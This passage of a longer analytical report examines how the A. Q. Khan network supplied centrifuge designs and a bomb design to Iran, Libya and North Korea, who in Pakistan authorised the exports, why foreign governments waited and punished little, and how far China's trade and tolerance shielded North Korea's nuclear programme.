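| North Korea | About two dozen P-1s and P-2s, at some point between 1997 and 2002 | Very likely made its own before 2001 | Showed visitors a plant with 2,000 centrifuges in 2010 |

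The designs saved the buyers a lot of research. Iran did not have to work out the shape of the rotor or how to connect the machines, and Albright and Hinderstein think it skipped many difficult steps. Libya's foreign expert spent about ten years without getting a centrifuge to work, but its technicians ran one within about three years of receiving Khan's assembled P-1s.

Iran could not make a reliable centrifuge from the drawings alone. It was still struggling to produce P-1 components in the late 1990s, and it first put uranium into a machine 12 years after its first purchase. Heinonen's rule of thumb is that experienced developers need about five years to go from testing single centrifuges to a plant with 1,000 to 2,000 of them. Iran took about 20 years to go from the drawings to a somewhat larger plant. The meetings in the late 1990s suggest that its engineers still needed advice from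 people who had built the machines.

North Korea did better with a small set of samples. Albright and Brannan (2011), in *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program*, thought North Korea had apparently outdone Iran in less time, if what it told Hecker was true. It already had a nuclear industry and exported missiles, so it had many of the engineers and workshops that Libya lacked. It could also make its own uranium hexafluoride. Iran acquired that ability with the help of Chinese designs, but Libya never did.

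These comparisons are rough because the three programmes did not have equal chances to succeed. Iran assigned few people to centrifuge work until 1997, and later suspended enrichment under international pressure. Libya gave up its programme while parts were still arriving. North Korea may have begun research in the late 1980s, which would make its progress less remarkable. Still, the network was selling Libya a whole plant because Libya could not build one, which left Libya dependent on every supplier in the chain.

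A more capable buyer could change the design to avoid parts it couldn't get or make. The P-2's steel rotor has a flexible joint called a bellows. Iran avoided the bellows by using a shorter rotor made from a single tube of carbon fibre, which spun fast enough to match the P-2's output, according to ISIS. Iran said it began work on the P-2 only in 2002, six years after getting the drawings. Inspectors were at first suspicious because the contractor had modified the rotor so soon after supposedly seeing the drawings for the first time.

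### The electronic files

Libya gave inspectors several versions of its centrifuge drawings on electronic media, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004). After investigating the network further, the IAEA warned in its 2008 report that much of the network's sensitive information existed in electronic form, "enabling easier use and dissemination". This included information about centrifuges and, more worryingly, about weapon design.

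Members of the network had substantial information about making a nuclear weapon, some of it on computers. Some members also had documents about casting and machining highly enriched uranium and testing weapon components. These documents were more up to date than the related one that inspectors had found in Iran, so the network had more weapons information than its known customers had handed over.

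The files were much harder to recover than the equipment. Libya's centrifuge parts went to the United States in January 2004, where inspectors could count them and compare them with Libya's declarations. The IAEA also put Libya's bomb papers under seal outside the country, but inspectors could not tell from one set of papers how many copies of the files existed or who had them.

### Other possible customers

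Khan's associates also approached Iraq. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a man who said he represented Khan offered Iraqi intelligence a bomb design and help with enriching uranium and making a weapon. He said Khan could obtain materials from Western Europe through a company in Dubai. In 1995, UN inspectors found Iraqi memos about the offer. Iraqi intelligence officers thought Khan wanted money. The weapons scientists suspected a trap but advised asking for a sample, and later told inspectors they had never received one. Khan and the Pakistani government denied making the offer.

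Albright and Hinderstein cite reports that the network made offers to Egypt and Syria, and that both refused. Khan also travelled to Afghanistan between 1997 and 2003, which led to suspicions that he or his associates had offered help to al-Qaeda. There is much less evidence for this than for the offer to Iraq.

It is also unclear whether Iran or North Korea received the bomb design, and both deny it. Khan's associates offered a design to Iraq in 1990 and supplied one to Libya about 11 years later, so they could well have offered one to their other customers. The hemisphere document shows that Iran got at least some information relevant to weapons, but the document is not a bomb design.

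Some of the network's goods also went missing. In August 2004, investigators were still looking for a shipment of uranium-processing equipment that had never reached Libya. Libyan officials said some centrifuge components they had ordered had not arrived either. In the Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Questions Remain About Libya*, a State Department official offered three possible explanations: Khan's suppliers had cheated Libya, the parts had gone back to the sender, or somebody else had them.

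## Who was held responsible for the Khan network

When Khan confessed on television in February 2004, he said there was "never ever any kind of authorization" for his sales from any government official. Musharraf pardoned him the next day. The confession gave Pakistan deniability, an arrangement or account that lets a state disown the acts of its officials or protected citizens.

Khan's laboratories operated with few controls long before Pakistan had to explain his exports. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007) reports that they had almost unlimited money, the use of cargo planes, and no customs inspections on imports or exports. This presumably helped Khan import forbidden equipment for Pakistan's bomb. It also let him export equipment, and left few records of who had approved it.

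Our judgment of the United States depends on how far the Pakistani state was involved. If Khan hid his sales from his government, Washington only had to persuade Pakistan to police one man, but if the army had approved them, Washington was maintaining an alliance with the people responsible.

### Khan's changing story

*The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (Pollack, 2012) describes a letter Khan wrote to his wife on 10 December 2003, the day a Pakistani newspaper reported the arrest of senior managers from his laboratories. Khan wrote that he had sent Iran drawings and components at the request of a general, who "must have got money for it ($1 million)". He also wrote that another general had taken a $3 million bribe from North Korea through him in the late 1990s, then told him to supply "some drawings and machines". He mentioned Libya without giving details, and told his wife how to get his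 story to sympathetic journalists.

Eight weeks later Khan took all the blame on television. After Musharraf's power weakened, Khan said the military agency in charge of nuclear security had written the confession for him, and that he had insisted on adding only that he acted in good faith. At other times he blamed the military alone, foreigners alone, or himself.

The letter is decent evidence about who the customers were. Khan wrote it before his own arrest, and he named Libya nine days before Libya publicly gave up its weapons programme. It is weaker evidence about who authorised the sales, because he already expected the generals to make him a scapegoat and was preparing his defence. The confession is weaker still, because Khan made it in custody and it suited the people holding him.

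### State policy, a general's deal or private business

There are three main explanations for the exports. Pakistan's government may have decided on them as policy, particular generals may have approved them without the civilian government, or Khan may have sold the technology for himself and hidden it from his superiors. The evidence supports different explanations for different customers.

The first sale to Iran, in 1987, looks mostly like private business. Pollack traces it to employees of a German engineering company that sold equipment to Khan, and says Khan split a few million dollars with his partners. But Pakistan had reportedly signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Iran in 1986, and it trained Iranian scientists in 1988, so Pakistani officials had their own nuclear contacts with Iran.

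There is better evidence that a general became involved later. Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, said that General Mirza Aslam Beg, army chief from 1988 to 1991, told him in 1990 that without enough American support, Pakistan would share nuclear technology with Iran. Robert Oakley, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, said Beg told him in 1991 of an understanding under which Iran would pay for nuclear help with oil and conventional weapons. Beg called Rowen's account a lie. He later admitted that Khan had told him about a transfer of used centrifuges, but said Khan had assured him they were outdated.

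Benazir Bhutto, who was prime minister for part of this period, said that officers and scientists had asked her several times to allow nuclear exports. Squassoni's 2004 article *Closing Pandora's Box* reports that Bhutto adopted a policy against such exports in December 1988. Beg had kept her out of Khan's laboratories, saying briefings there were need-to-know. Her account fits a deal made by a general better than a government-wide policy, but she had her own record to protect. She thought it improbable that centrifuge parts had gone to Iran in 1994 and 1995, when she was prime minister again, but Tahir said he shipped them then.

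Official involvement is most likely in the case of North Korea, because Khan's laboratories were already running a state missile deal with Pyongyang and aircraft were already flying between the two countries. According to Pollack, Khan later admitted sending centrifuges as part of the payment for the missiles. He also reportedly told investigators that three army chiefs, including Musharraf, had known of his help to North Korea. Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the military's nuclear planning division, said senior commanders knew nothing about it until 2000.

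In 2011 The Washington Post published a letter that appeared to support Khan's story about the bribe. It was dated 15 July 1998 and apparently signed by Jon Byong Ho, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011) describes as North Korea's most senior manager of missile and nuclear trade. North Korean Economy Watch's *A.Q. Kahn claims Pakistan military sold nuclear technology to the DPRK* reproduces part of the letter, in which the writer told Khan that one military official had received $3 million and a second had received half a million dollars and some jewellery. He asked for the "agreed documents, components, etc." to be sent back on the plane that was bringing missile parts.

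The alleged recipient of the $3 million was Jehangir Karamat, then the army chief. He said the letter was untrue and other Pakistani officials called it a fake, but some Western intelligence officials disagreed, according to KUNC's *Papers Show North Korean Bribes For Pakistan's Nuclear Know-How* (2011). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recounts that Khan gave the letter to Simon Henderson, a British journalist, who passed it to the newspaper because he lacked the resources to authenticate it. The newspaper couldn't verify the details either.

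The $3 million matches the figure in Khan's letter to his wife, but both letters came from Khan, so the match adds little. If the North Korean letter is genuine, it supports the idea that particular generals made a deal, because North Korea would have had less need to bribe anyone if Pakistan had already decided to supply the centrifuges. However, officers can also take money for things their government has agreed to do.

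Libya is the strongest evidence that Khan acted on his own. David Albright told Pollack that people would have noticed if Khan had tried to make 10,000 centrifuges in his laboratories' workshops. Khan moved the work abroad, which he would have had much less reason to do if his government had approved it. Quartz's *For Islam and against America* also treats Libya as an "open-and-shut case" of the network working independently.

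Khan may not have needed anyone's permission to sell the bomb design, even though it was one of the state's most closely held secrets. Albright and Hinderstein point out in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that the people who took the handwritten notes found with the design mocked the head of the rival Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission. They therefore seem to have worked for Khan, who may have had his own copy of the design.

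An arms fair in Karachi in November 2000, where Khan's laboratories had a stand, is more awkward for Pakistan. A reporter from Jane's, a British defence publisher, said he picked up brochures for nuclear technology there and that the staff assured him the government had approved everything on offer for export. Pakistani intelligence denied that the brochures were authentic, but Breivik and Toft were unconvinced because the government had already advertised that it could export nuclear equipment.

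Pakistani officers probably knew about some of the sales to Iran and North Korea, and may have ordered them. There is much less evidence that any cabinet adopted the exports as policy. This is a weaker defence of Pakistan than it might seem, because the army controlled the nuclear programme, and any army chief who approved a transfer had the power to stop it.

Musharraf could have stopped Khan's travel and searched his accounts and papers without waiting for evidence from Washington. After Musharraf took power in 1999, an anti-corruption bureau reported that Khan owned several expensive houses and had $8 million in bank accounts. In 2000, military intelligence searched a plane that Khan had chartered to North Korea, but found nothing. Musharraf removed Khan from the laboratories in March 2001, but made him an adviser and let him keep travelling. Musharraf later acknowledged that he had long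 suspected Khan, but said the Americans gave him no convincing evidence until autumn 2003. Mishra (2006), in *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case*, argues that Musharraf is responsible for what happened after the American warnings of 2000, including the delivery of the bomb design to Libya.

### What foreign governments knew

Foreign governments had been collecting evidence about Khan for almost 30 years. They first learned about his theft and his purchases for Pakistan, and only later about his exports.

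| Period | What governments knew or suspected | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s to 1975 | Dutch intelligence noticed that Khan was asking technical questions unrelated to his job | His employer moved him off enrichment work in October 1975 |
| 1983 to 1985 | The Dutch had enough evidence to convict him of stealing centrifuge secrets | A court sentenced him in absentia to four years, but the case collapsed because he had never properly received the summons |
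| Early 1990s | Western agencies suspected Pakistani help to Iran's centrifuge programme | Little |
| 2000 | Britain and the United States learned that Khan was supplying a customer thought to be Libya | US officials raised their suspicions about his laboratories with Pakistan |
| 2002 | British intelligence knew that Khan was running the business through Dubai and making parts in Malaysia | The agencies kept watching |
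| October 2003 | US officials had detailed evidence of Khan's movements and deals | They showed it to Musharraf and had the BBC China stopped |

One early warning came from Frits Veerman, a photographer who worked with Khan. Veerman said he told his superiors in 1975 that Khan had asked him for pictures of centrifuges. He later said Dutch officials had told him not to take his suspicions to the press. After Khan's conviction was overturned, the Dutch government decided not to try him again, saying that Pakistani security made it impossible to serve him with a summons. Yet Khan visited the Netherlands repeatedly in the 1980s, reportedly allowed in because the CIA still wanted to watch him.

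The warnings about Iran were less specific. Albright says American intelligence believed in the early 1990s that Pakistan had given Iran drawings, but lacked enough proof to win political support for action. The first Bush administration did little about what Beg had told Rowen, and apparently did not pass it on to President Clinton's officials.

Washington also said very little in public. From 1997 the CIA sent Congress unclassified reports twice a year on the spread of dangerous weapons. The Congressional Research Service found that these reports regularly named China, Russia and North Korea as key suppliers but never named Pakistan, even after intelligence agencies had begun to penetrate Khan's network. In June 2001 Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage told the Financial Times that retired Pakistani nuclear employees might be spreading technology to North Korea and other states.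 Weeks later another US official said the cooperation was limited to missiles. These officials may have been protecting a secret operation, an ally, or both.

### The seizure of the BBC China

On 4 October 2003 the BBC China, a German-flagged ship bound for Tripoli, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) recounts that US and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. US military trucks took five containers to a guarded warehouse nearby. When the ship reached Libya, the Libyans told the Americans and the IAEA that another crate of centrifuge parts was still on board.

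The agencies kept the seizure secret at first because it was more useful in private talks, where they could show Musharraf and the Libyans physical evidence without revealing how they had learned of the shipment. *Case Study*, the chapter on Libya by the 2005 US commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, calls the interception a critical factor in Libya's decision to open its programmes to inspection. Other factors also contributed, since Muammar Gaddafi had been trying to improve relations with the West for years and his nuclear programme was going badly.

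Musharraf was slower to respond. Armitage showed him evidence against Khan in October, but Pakistan acted against Khan himself only in January and February 2004, after Iran and Libya had exposed him. Secretary of State Colin Powell recalled telling Musharraf that the United States would make the matter public within weeks and that he needed to deal with it first.

### Few punishments

Khan spent the next few years under house arrest but kept the money he had made. Musharraf said he "had to pardon him to satisfy the public", who regarded Khan as a hero. Days later the government said the pardon was conditional and covered only the charges made so far. Khan died in 2021 without standing trial in Pakistan.

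Pakistan questioned up to 25 of Khan's employees and announced charges against four scientists and three retired officers, but by early 2007 it had prosecuted none of them, according to Breivik and Toft. It refused to let the IAEA or the United States interview Khan, citing the secrecy of its weapons programme. The IAEA could send written questions, but some apparently went unanswered, and outsiders could not tell whether the answers were complete or really came from Khan. In May 2006 Pakistan's Foreign Ministry declared the matter closed.

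Khan's foreign partners were not punished much more severely than he was. By early 2007, eight countries had charged about 15 people. The longest sentence was a little over seven years, for a German who had falsified export documents. Henk Slebos, a university friend of Khan's, had shipped goods to Pakistan for years. A Dutch court gave him four months in prison and a fine, and he appealed. South African prosecutors dropped their charges against the owner of a firm that had made equipment for Libya, apparently in return for his testimony. Malaysia held Tahir without trial from May 2004 until June 2008, then released him.

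Weak laws explain part of this. Many centrifuge parts were not on any control list, and few of their makers knew what they were for. Governments also withheld evidence from each other. Switzerland asked the United States for information about the Tinner family but did not get it, and some observers suspected that the Tinners had made a deal with the CIA. If so, a prosecution might have exposed how the agency got inside the network.

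Washington was easy on Pakistan. When a reporter asked about the pardon, State Department spokesman Richard Boucher said it was not "a matter for the United States to sit in judgment on". On 18 March 2004, six weeks after the confession, Powell announced that Pakistan would become a major non-NATO ally, a status that makes it easier to obtain American military equipment. The Bush administration was also planning $3 billion in aid over five years. Squassoni argued that the administration should at least have made this aid conditional on access to Khan. In December 2004 President Bush urged Musharraf to get more information from Khan but did not ask to question Khan directly, according to Dawn's *No tension over access to AQ Khan*.

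The administration did try to stop other smugglers by proposing tighter export controls and more interceptions at sea, and the United Nations passed a resolution requiring all states to control such exports. As in the 1980s, Washington was willing to act against suppliers and middlemen as long as this did not threaten its relations with Pakistan.

Investigators faced the same limits in a second smuggling case. In January 2004 US agents arrested Asher Karni, an Israeli dealer living in South Africa, for shipping a company in Islamabad high-speed switches that can detonate a nuclear weapon. The manufacturer had secretly disabled the switches. American investigators wanted to go to Pakistan to pursue the case, but the State Department reportedly blocked the trip. A grand jury indicted the Pakistani buyer in April 2005, while he was still free in Pakistan.

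China had its own reasons to want the affair over, since the design found in Libya seemed to be Chinese. Its reported response was mostly private. Mishra writes that Chinese officials urged Musharraf to end the controversy because they feared Khan would publicly describe his links with China. Mishra worked at an Indian government-funded institute, which had reason to stress China's role, but the story is plausible because Khan could have contradicted China's denials. Despite the discovery in Libya, the Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China later in 2004.

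### Was it right to wait?

The intelligence agencies' main defence is that they left the network running so they could find all of it. Between 2000 and 2003 this was a reasonable plan. British and American officers identified key members, the Malaysian factory, and some of the network's banks and shipping companies. They also learned that the network had supplied Libya with a bomb design. Musharraf later said that the information he received in 2000 was too vague to act on, and the agencies had much better evidence by late 2003. If they had moved too soon, they might have lost their sources and left most of the network intact.

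But the network kept delivering while they watched. Libya received most of its uranium hexafluoride, the bomb design and three shipments of parts from the Malaysian factory before the seizure. North Korea may also have received centrifuges as late as 2002. The agencies probably did not know about every delivery in time to stop it. The harm from waiting looked smaller than it might have been because Libya, unlike North Korea, decided to hand everything over.

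Waiting also looked more dangerous at the time than it does now. In 2001, US analysts estimated that Libya could have a nuclear weapon as early as 2007; two years earlier, they had estimated 2015. They later found that 2007 was unrealistic because Libya could not use most of what it had bought, but the officials who chose to keep watching did not know this. British intelligence became particularly worried about Libya's progress in January 2003, and no one stopped a ship until nine months later.

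The agencies did not find everything, either. Olli Heinonen told Pollack that the IAEA found records of shipments it could never trace, and that members of the network spoke of a "fourth customer" whom investigators did not identify. The CIA believed that Khan had charged Libya $100 million, but when its officers mentioned this figure to the Libyans, the Libyans said they had thought it was $200 million.

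The case for waiting to act is much weaker for the years before 2000. In the 1970s and 1980s, intelligence agencies watched Khan as he helped Pakistan make bomb fuel and then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, but they failed to see that he had become an exporter. The Arms Control Association criticised Washington for tracking him for more than two decades while making "little attempt" to break up his network. A Dutch arrest in 1975 would have lost some intelligence, but it might have kept Khan and his knowledge out of Pakistan's programme.

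Secrecy can explain some of the leniency before the network's exposure. In March 2003, the State Department told Congress that the facts about possible nuclear transfers from Pakistan to North Korea did not warrant sanctions. Penalties then might have warned Khan that the Americans knew what he was doing. By February 2004 he was already in custody, so penalties could no longer alert him, and investigators needed his testimony most. After waiting years to map the network, the US government had strong reason to insist on questioning him.

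The war against al-Qaeda explains the later leniency better. Unnamed US officials said in 2005 that they had few ways to press Musharraf because they needed his help against terrorism. They had some reason for caution, because many Pakistanis already accused him of giving in to the Americans over Khan. But the US government did not test whether he would give it access to Khan in exchange for some of its aid.

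Bush was still complaining about the lack of information when Vladimir Putin visited the Oval Office in September 2005. Bush told Putin that he kept reminding Musharraf that Washington wanted to know what Khan and his associates had said. "Either he's getting nothing, or he's not being forthcoming," Bush said, according to a transcript quoted by Firstpost. The National Security Archive (2025) obtained transcripts of the two leaders' conversations through a lawsuit.

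## China's tolerance of a nuclear-armed North Korea

North Korea was the only one of Khan's three known customers that went on to build a bomb. It made its first bombs from plutonium produced in its own reactor at Yongbyon and tested one in October 2006. Khan's centrifuges gave it a second source of bomb fuel. China, its main patron, had given Pakistan a weapon design and bomb fuel, but there is no good evidence that it gave North Korea either. The charge against China is that it could have stopped North Korea and chose not to.

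This charge is plausible because North Korea depends heavily on China. It is hard to prove because China has never imposed a long oil cutoff, its strongest means of pressure, so nobody knows whether that would have worked.

### How much North Korea depends on China

China accounted for 98% of North Korea's official trade in 2025, according to ABC News' *What to know about North Korean leader Kim's summit* (2026). KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, put that trade at $3.07 billion, according to 헤럴드경제's *작년 북한 대외무역 16％ 증가…교역 확대 흐름 재개* (2026). North Korea bought about six times as much from China as it sold there, leaving a deficit of $2.19 billion. Chinese customs reported a lower total of $2.73 billion, according to AFP's *China-North Korea trade recovers to near pre-pandemic levels* (2026). KOTRA's total is probably higher because it includes an estimate of China's crude oil exports,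 which Chinese customs stopped reporting in 2014.

Trade between China and North Korea has kept growing in 2026. *North Korea-China trade soared to $300M last month ahead of bridge opening* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that it rose from $238 million in August to $299 million in September, as the two countries prepared to open their largest border bridge.

Oil matters more than its share of trade suggests, because North Korea produces almost none. Its crude comes mostly through a pipeline from the Chinese border city of Dandong. UN sanctions allow North Korea to import up to 4 million barrels of crude and 500,000 barrels of refined oil a year. South Korea's intelligence service estimates that North Korea got more than seven times the refined oil limit from China and Russia in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026). An opposition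 lawmaker made the estimate public.

China accounts for 98% of North Korea's official trade, but the figures leave out some of the country's income and don't show how it pays for its trade deficit. North Korea has sold Russia large quantities of shells and hundreds of short-range missiles since September 2023, and its hackers steal cryptocurrency. China could do great damage to the civilian economy, but Kim Jong Un has some income that Beijing doesn't control.

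### Why dependence does not give China control

A threat to cut off trade works only if Kim believes China would carry it out, and he has good reasons to doubt it. The two countries share a border of about 1,400 km. If the North Korean state collapsed, refugees would cross into China's north-east, and the country's nuclear weapons might be left unguarded. South Korea, a US ally that hosts about 28,500 American troops, might then absorb the North and share a border with China. China went to war in 1950 when American-led forces approached that border. Beijing Bulletin's *Xi Jinping gives tacit approval to Pyongyang's posture* cites Western estimates that perhaps 400,000 Chinese soldiers died in that war, about twice China's own figure.

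These fears give North Korea reverse leverage, the bargaining power a client has because its patron needs something from it. North Korea's leverage comes partly from its weakness, because the closer it seems to collapse, the more dangerous it is for China to put pressure on it. Pakistan, by contrast, had reverse leverage in the 1980s because it was useful against the Soviet Union.

China may overestimate this danger. In January 2020 North Korea closed its own border to keep out Covid-19. Its exports fell to $89 million that year and $82 million the next, about a third of their level after the 2017 sanctions, according to KOTRA. The government survived and there was no exodus, so a moderate cut in trade would probably not topple Kim. But he did not give up any weapons during those years either. Crude oil also probably kept flowing, so the closure is weak evidence of what an oil cut-off would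 do.

China also worries about losing North Korea to Russia. North Korea played Moscow and Beijing off against each other during the Cold War, and has been able to do so again since it began arming Russia for the war in Ukraine. South Korean intelligence believes that drone and missile technology is part of what Russia has given in return. Xi Jinping's visit to Pyongyang in June 2026 eased fears that Russia would become more influential there than China, according to The Star's *Xi leaves North Korea with renewed signs of China’s influence* (2026). In December, Kim called China his top foreign policy priority. Lim Soo-ho, an analyst at an institute run by South Korea's spy agency, told the Associated Press that Kim needs a "safety net" in case Russia loses interest when the war ends.

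Kim's return to Beijing suggests that Russia can't replace China, at least as a trading partner. China's fear that North Korea would collapse better explains what it did between 2003 and 2017. Its fear of losing North Korea to Moscow explains little about that period, because Russia was offering North Korea far less then.

### The talks of 2003 and the oil pipeline

In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a few weeks after expelling international inspectors. It wanted to negotiate only with the United States, which refused to meet it alone. China brought the two together in Beijing in April, and in August it hosted the first round of six-party talks, which also included Japan, Russia and South Korea.

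Press reports said that China had shut the oil pipeline for about three days in late February or early March as a warning. China blamed a technical fault, which is possible. A long stoppage in winter is risky because the pipeline carries a waxy crude that can solidify and block it, but that would be an equally good reason to keep a deliberate stoppage short. No government has published evidence that settles the question.

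The oil stoppage may have led North Korea to agree to talks, but the timing also fits other explanations. The United States was about to invade Iraq, which gave North Korea and China a strong reason to start talking, and China reportedly offered aid. Even if the stoppage did work, Kim Jong Il, the leader at the time, gave up very little by agreeing to talk, and his engineers kept working on the bomb.

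### China's reaction to the 2006 test

North Korea gave China about 20 minutes' notice of its first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006. China publicly called the test "brazen", an unusually harsh word for an ally, and backed UN sanctions five days later. But it was reluctant to stop and search North Korean ships, and it kept most trade going.

Chinese customs recorded no crude oil exports to North Korea in September 2006, and some observers took this as another secret cut. Any cut that month came before the nuclear test, so it could not have been punishment for it, but it might have been a response to the missiles North Korea launched in July. China's reported exports for all of 2006 were about the same as in 2005, so any cut was brief and China soon made up the difference.

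North Korea agreed on 31 October to return to the six-party talks, and in July 2007 it shut down the Yongbyon reactor. This was more than it had conceded in 2003, and Chinese anger probably contributed. But the United States had also offered fuel aid and released about $25 million of North Korean money frozen at a bank in Macau. The talks broke down over inspections, and North Korea tested a second bomb in May 2009.

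China's response to the second test is better evidence of tolerance than its response to the first. It voted for more sanctions, then sent its premier, Wen Jiabao, to Pyongyang in October with promises of aid. Trade between the two countries was about $1.7 billion in 2006. By 2013, the year of North Korea's third test, it had passed $6.5 billion, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). If China had wanted to use trade to restrain North Korea, it is unlikely to have let that trade nearly quadruple over a period that included three nuclear tests.

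### The squeeze of 2017 and what followed

China came closest to putting real economic pressure on North Korea in 2017. It stopped buying North Korean coal in February. In the autumn, after North Korea had tested two intercontinental missiles and what was probably a hydrogen bomb, China ordered joint ventures with North Korean companies to close. New UN sanctions banned most of what North Korea sold abroad, including seafood and textiles, and China enforced them much more strictly than earlier ones. North Korea's exports fell by 86%, from $1.77 billion in 2017 to $243 million in 2018.

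China had several reasons to put pressure on North Korea. Donald Trump was threatening war and had begun to penalise Chinese firms, including a bank in Dandong. Relations with Kim were also bad. He had never visited Beijing as leader, and he carried out his sixth nuclear test on the day Xi was opening an international summit in Xiamen. Yet China would not agree to cut off crude oil, and the new sanctions capped the supply at roughly its existing level.

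It is hard to say how much the pressure achieved. It was already severe in November 2017, when Kim tested his largest missile yet and announced that his nuclear force was complete. He then turned to diplomacy and tested no more long-range missiles until 2022, though he kept making bomb fuel. Sanctions may have persuaded him to stop testing, but he may also have stopped because he had what he needed.

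China began to soften toward North Korea in 2018, as Kim prepared to meet Trump. China did not want the two to reach a deal without it, so it had a reason to be friendly. Kim made his first trip to Beijing as leader that March and saw Xi several more times over the next year or so.

Enforcement has since become much looser. South Korean intelligence estimates that North Korea exported about 1.5 million tons of coal in 2025, despite a complete UN ban, and that it has tried to sell more to China by labelling it as Russian. Sino-NK's *Wigs, Eyelashes, and Ore* (2026) found that a company in Dandong advertised that it imported North Korean lead ore, which UN sanctions explicitly prohibit, so Chinese officials could have found it without spying.

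China still enforces some of the sanctions. Trade in 2025 was less than half the 2013 level, and North Korea's main declared exports to China are now wigs and false eyelashes, which its workers make from Chinese materials. Lim thinks limits on machinery imports are still a major obstacle to North Korea's growth. China seems to allow enough trade to keep North Korea stable while withholding much of what Kim wants.

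### Missile launchers sold as timber trucks

In April 2012 North Korea paraded what appeared to be a new long-range missile, the KN-08, on six Chinese vehicles with eight axles each. A mobile launcher makes a missile much harder to destroy, because the crew can hide it and move it before firing. UN sanctions prohibited anyone from selling North Korea such launchers.

The UN's panel of experts on North Korea found that features of the cabs, fenders, exhausts, fuel tanks and tyres exactly matched those of the WS51200, an off-road truck made by Hubei Sanjiang Space Wanshan Special Vehicle Company (United Nations, 2013). China told the Security Council's sanctions committee in October 2012 that Wanshan had exported six "lumber transporters" to North Korea in 2011. It said that the vehicles differed substantially from missile launchers and could not carry or launch missiles, and that nobody had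 broken the sanctions or Chinese law.

China also gave the panel a copy of the buyer's certificate, dated 5 November 2010, in which a trading company under North Korea's Forestry Ministry declared that the six trucks were for transporting timber. The panel concluded that North Korea had most likely broken this promise on purpose and converted the trucks into launchers itself. The panel found no rule against selling North Korea timber trucks, but said the details of the deal were still unclear.

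Those details make it hard to see Wanshan as merely the victim of a lie. Wanshan's ultimate parent was the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile manufacturer. On 19 October 2010, the corporation announced that it was exporting WS51200s for the first time, to a "non-governmental" foreign customer, in a deal worth 30 million yuan. It had been negotiating since 2008 and described the vehicle as military technology adapted for civilian use. If this was the North Korean deal, as the date and price suggest, the customer in fact belonged to a government ministry, and the corporation announced the sale more than two weeks before the date on the certificate. Daily NK's *UN Accuses North Korea of Lumber Lies* puts the price at about $4.9 million, or roughly $800,000 per truck. That was a high price for trucks meant to carry logs, and the buyer was a state known for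 its missiles.

The Washington Times (2013) reported the harsher view that disguised sales like this were typical of China's covert arms proliferation. If officials in Beijing knew what the trucks were for, the sale was sponsorship. There is no public proof that they knew, and Wanshan's announcement of the deal is some evidence that they didn't, since a company hiding an illegal sale would have been foolish to announce it. It seems more likely that Wanshan wanted the sale and accepted convenient paperwork, and that no official asked questions. That would be serious neglect, because the state owned Wanshan and could have learned about the deal without a spy or a customs inspector.

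China's conduct after the parade looks more like tolerance. It could see its trucks on television with missiles on them, yet it still maintained that they could not carry missiles, and it announced no punishment for Wanshan. In July 2017 North Korea used a vehicle of the same type to carry its first intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-14, to the launch site. Two members of the panel had doubted whether the launchers on parade would work, and some analysts had thought the missiles on them were fakes.

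Washington did not press the matter very far. In February 2013 State Department officials told the panel that, as they understood it, China had exported only trucks. This was literally true, and it let the administration avoid a quarrel with Beijing while negotiating new sanctions over North Korea's third test. The State Department had similarly given China the benefit of the doubt over the M-11 missiles it sent to Pakistan.

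The next UN resolution, in March 2013, called on governments to refuse North Korea anything they judged could help its nuclear or missile programmes, even if it gave official assurances about how it would use the goods. A seller could no longer rely on a certificate like Wanshan's.

The panel described another shipment that had passed through China. In May 2012 South Korea intercepted about ten tonnes of graphite cylinders, suitable for making missile parts, on a Chinese container ship at Busan. The Chinese port of Tianjin had let the cargo through, labelled as lead pipes and bound for Syria. According to South Korea, the real sender was a branch of a North Korean company that had been under UN sanctions since 2009, so North Korea could be a supplier as well as a buyer. China replied that the Chinese company involved had not known what the cargo was, and promised to punish any company that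 had broken the rules.

### Did North Korea need China's protection?

Narang counts North Korea, Israel and Pakistan among the countries that built the bomb through "sheltered pursuit". In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, he claims that North Korea could not have succeeded without China's shelter.

One could argue that North Korea built its weapons despite China's opposition and protected itself without China's help. About half of South Koreans live in the Seoul region, which reaches the border, and many are within range of North Korean artillery. In June 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but it feared a war that could kill hundreds of thousands of people and negotiated a freeze on the reactor instead. North Korea had no reliable nuclear weapon at the time, and American officials seem to have worried much more about Seoul than about China.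 North Korea also gave China little notice of its 2006 test and held another test during Xi's summit in 2017, which suggests that Kim Jong Il and his son were not waiting for Beijing's permission.

These two accounts are partly about different dangers. North Korea's artillery can deter an air strike, but it can't replace lost trade. Only China could protect North Korea from economic isolation, and it did so very effectively between 2006 and 2013. China may also have helped to deter an attack, since any American president planning one had to consider that China had entered the Korean War in 1950. Narang points to Syria, where Israel bombed a reactor of North Korean design in 2007. Syria had missiles that could reach Israeli cities, so the ability to retaliate does not always prevent an attack. But Seoul is far more exposed than Israel's cities were, and Israel expected Syria not to retaliate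 if Israel kept quiet about the raid.

Still, the evidence does not establish that North Korea needed China to build nuclear weapons. North Korea kept its nuclear programme through the 1990s, when it lost most of its Soviet trade and a famine killed hundreds of thousands of people, so it might well have continued through a Chinese embargo too. We can be more confident that trade with China made the programme cheaper and faster, and helped North Korea withstand sanctions.

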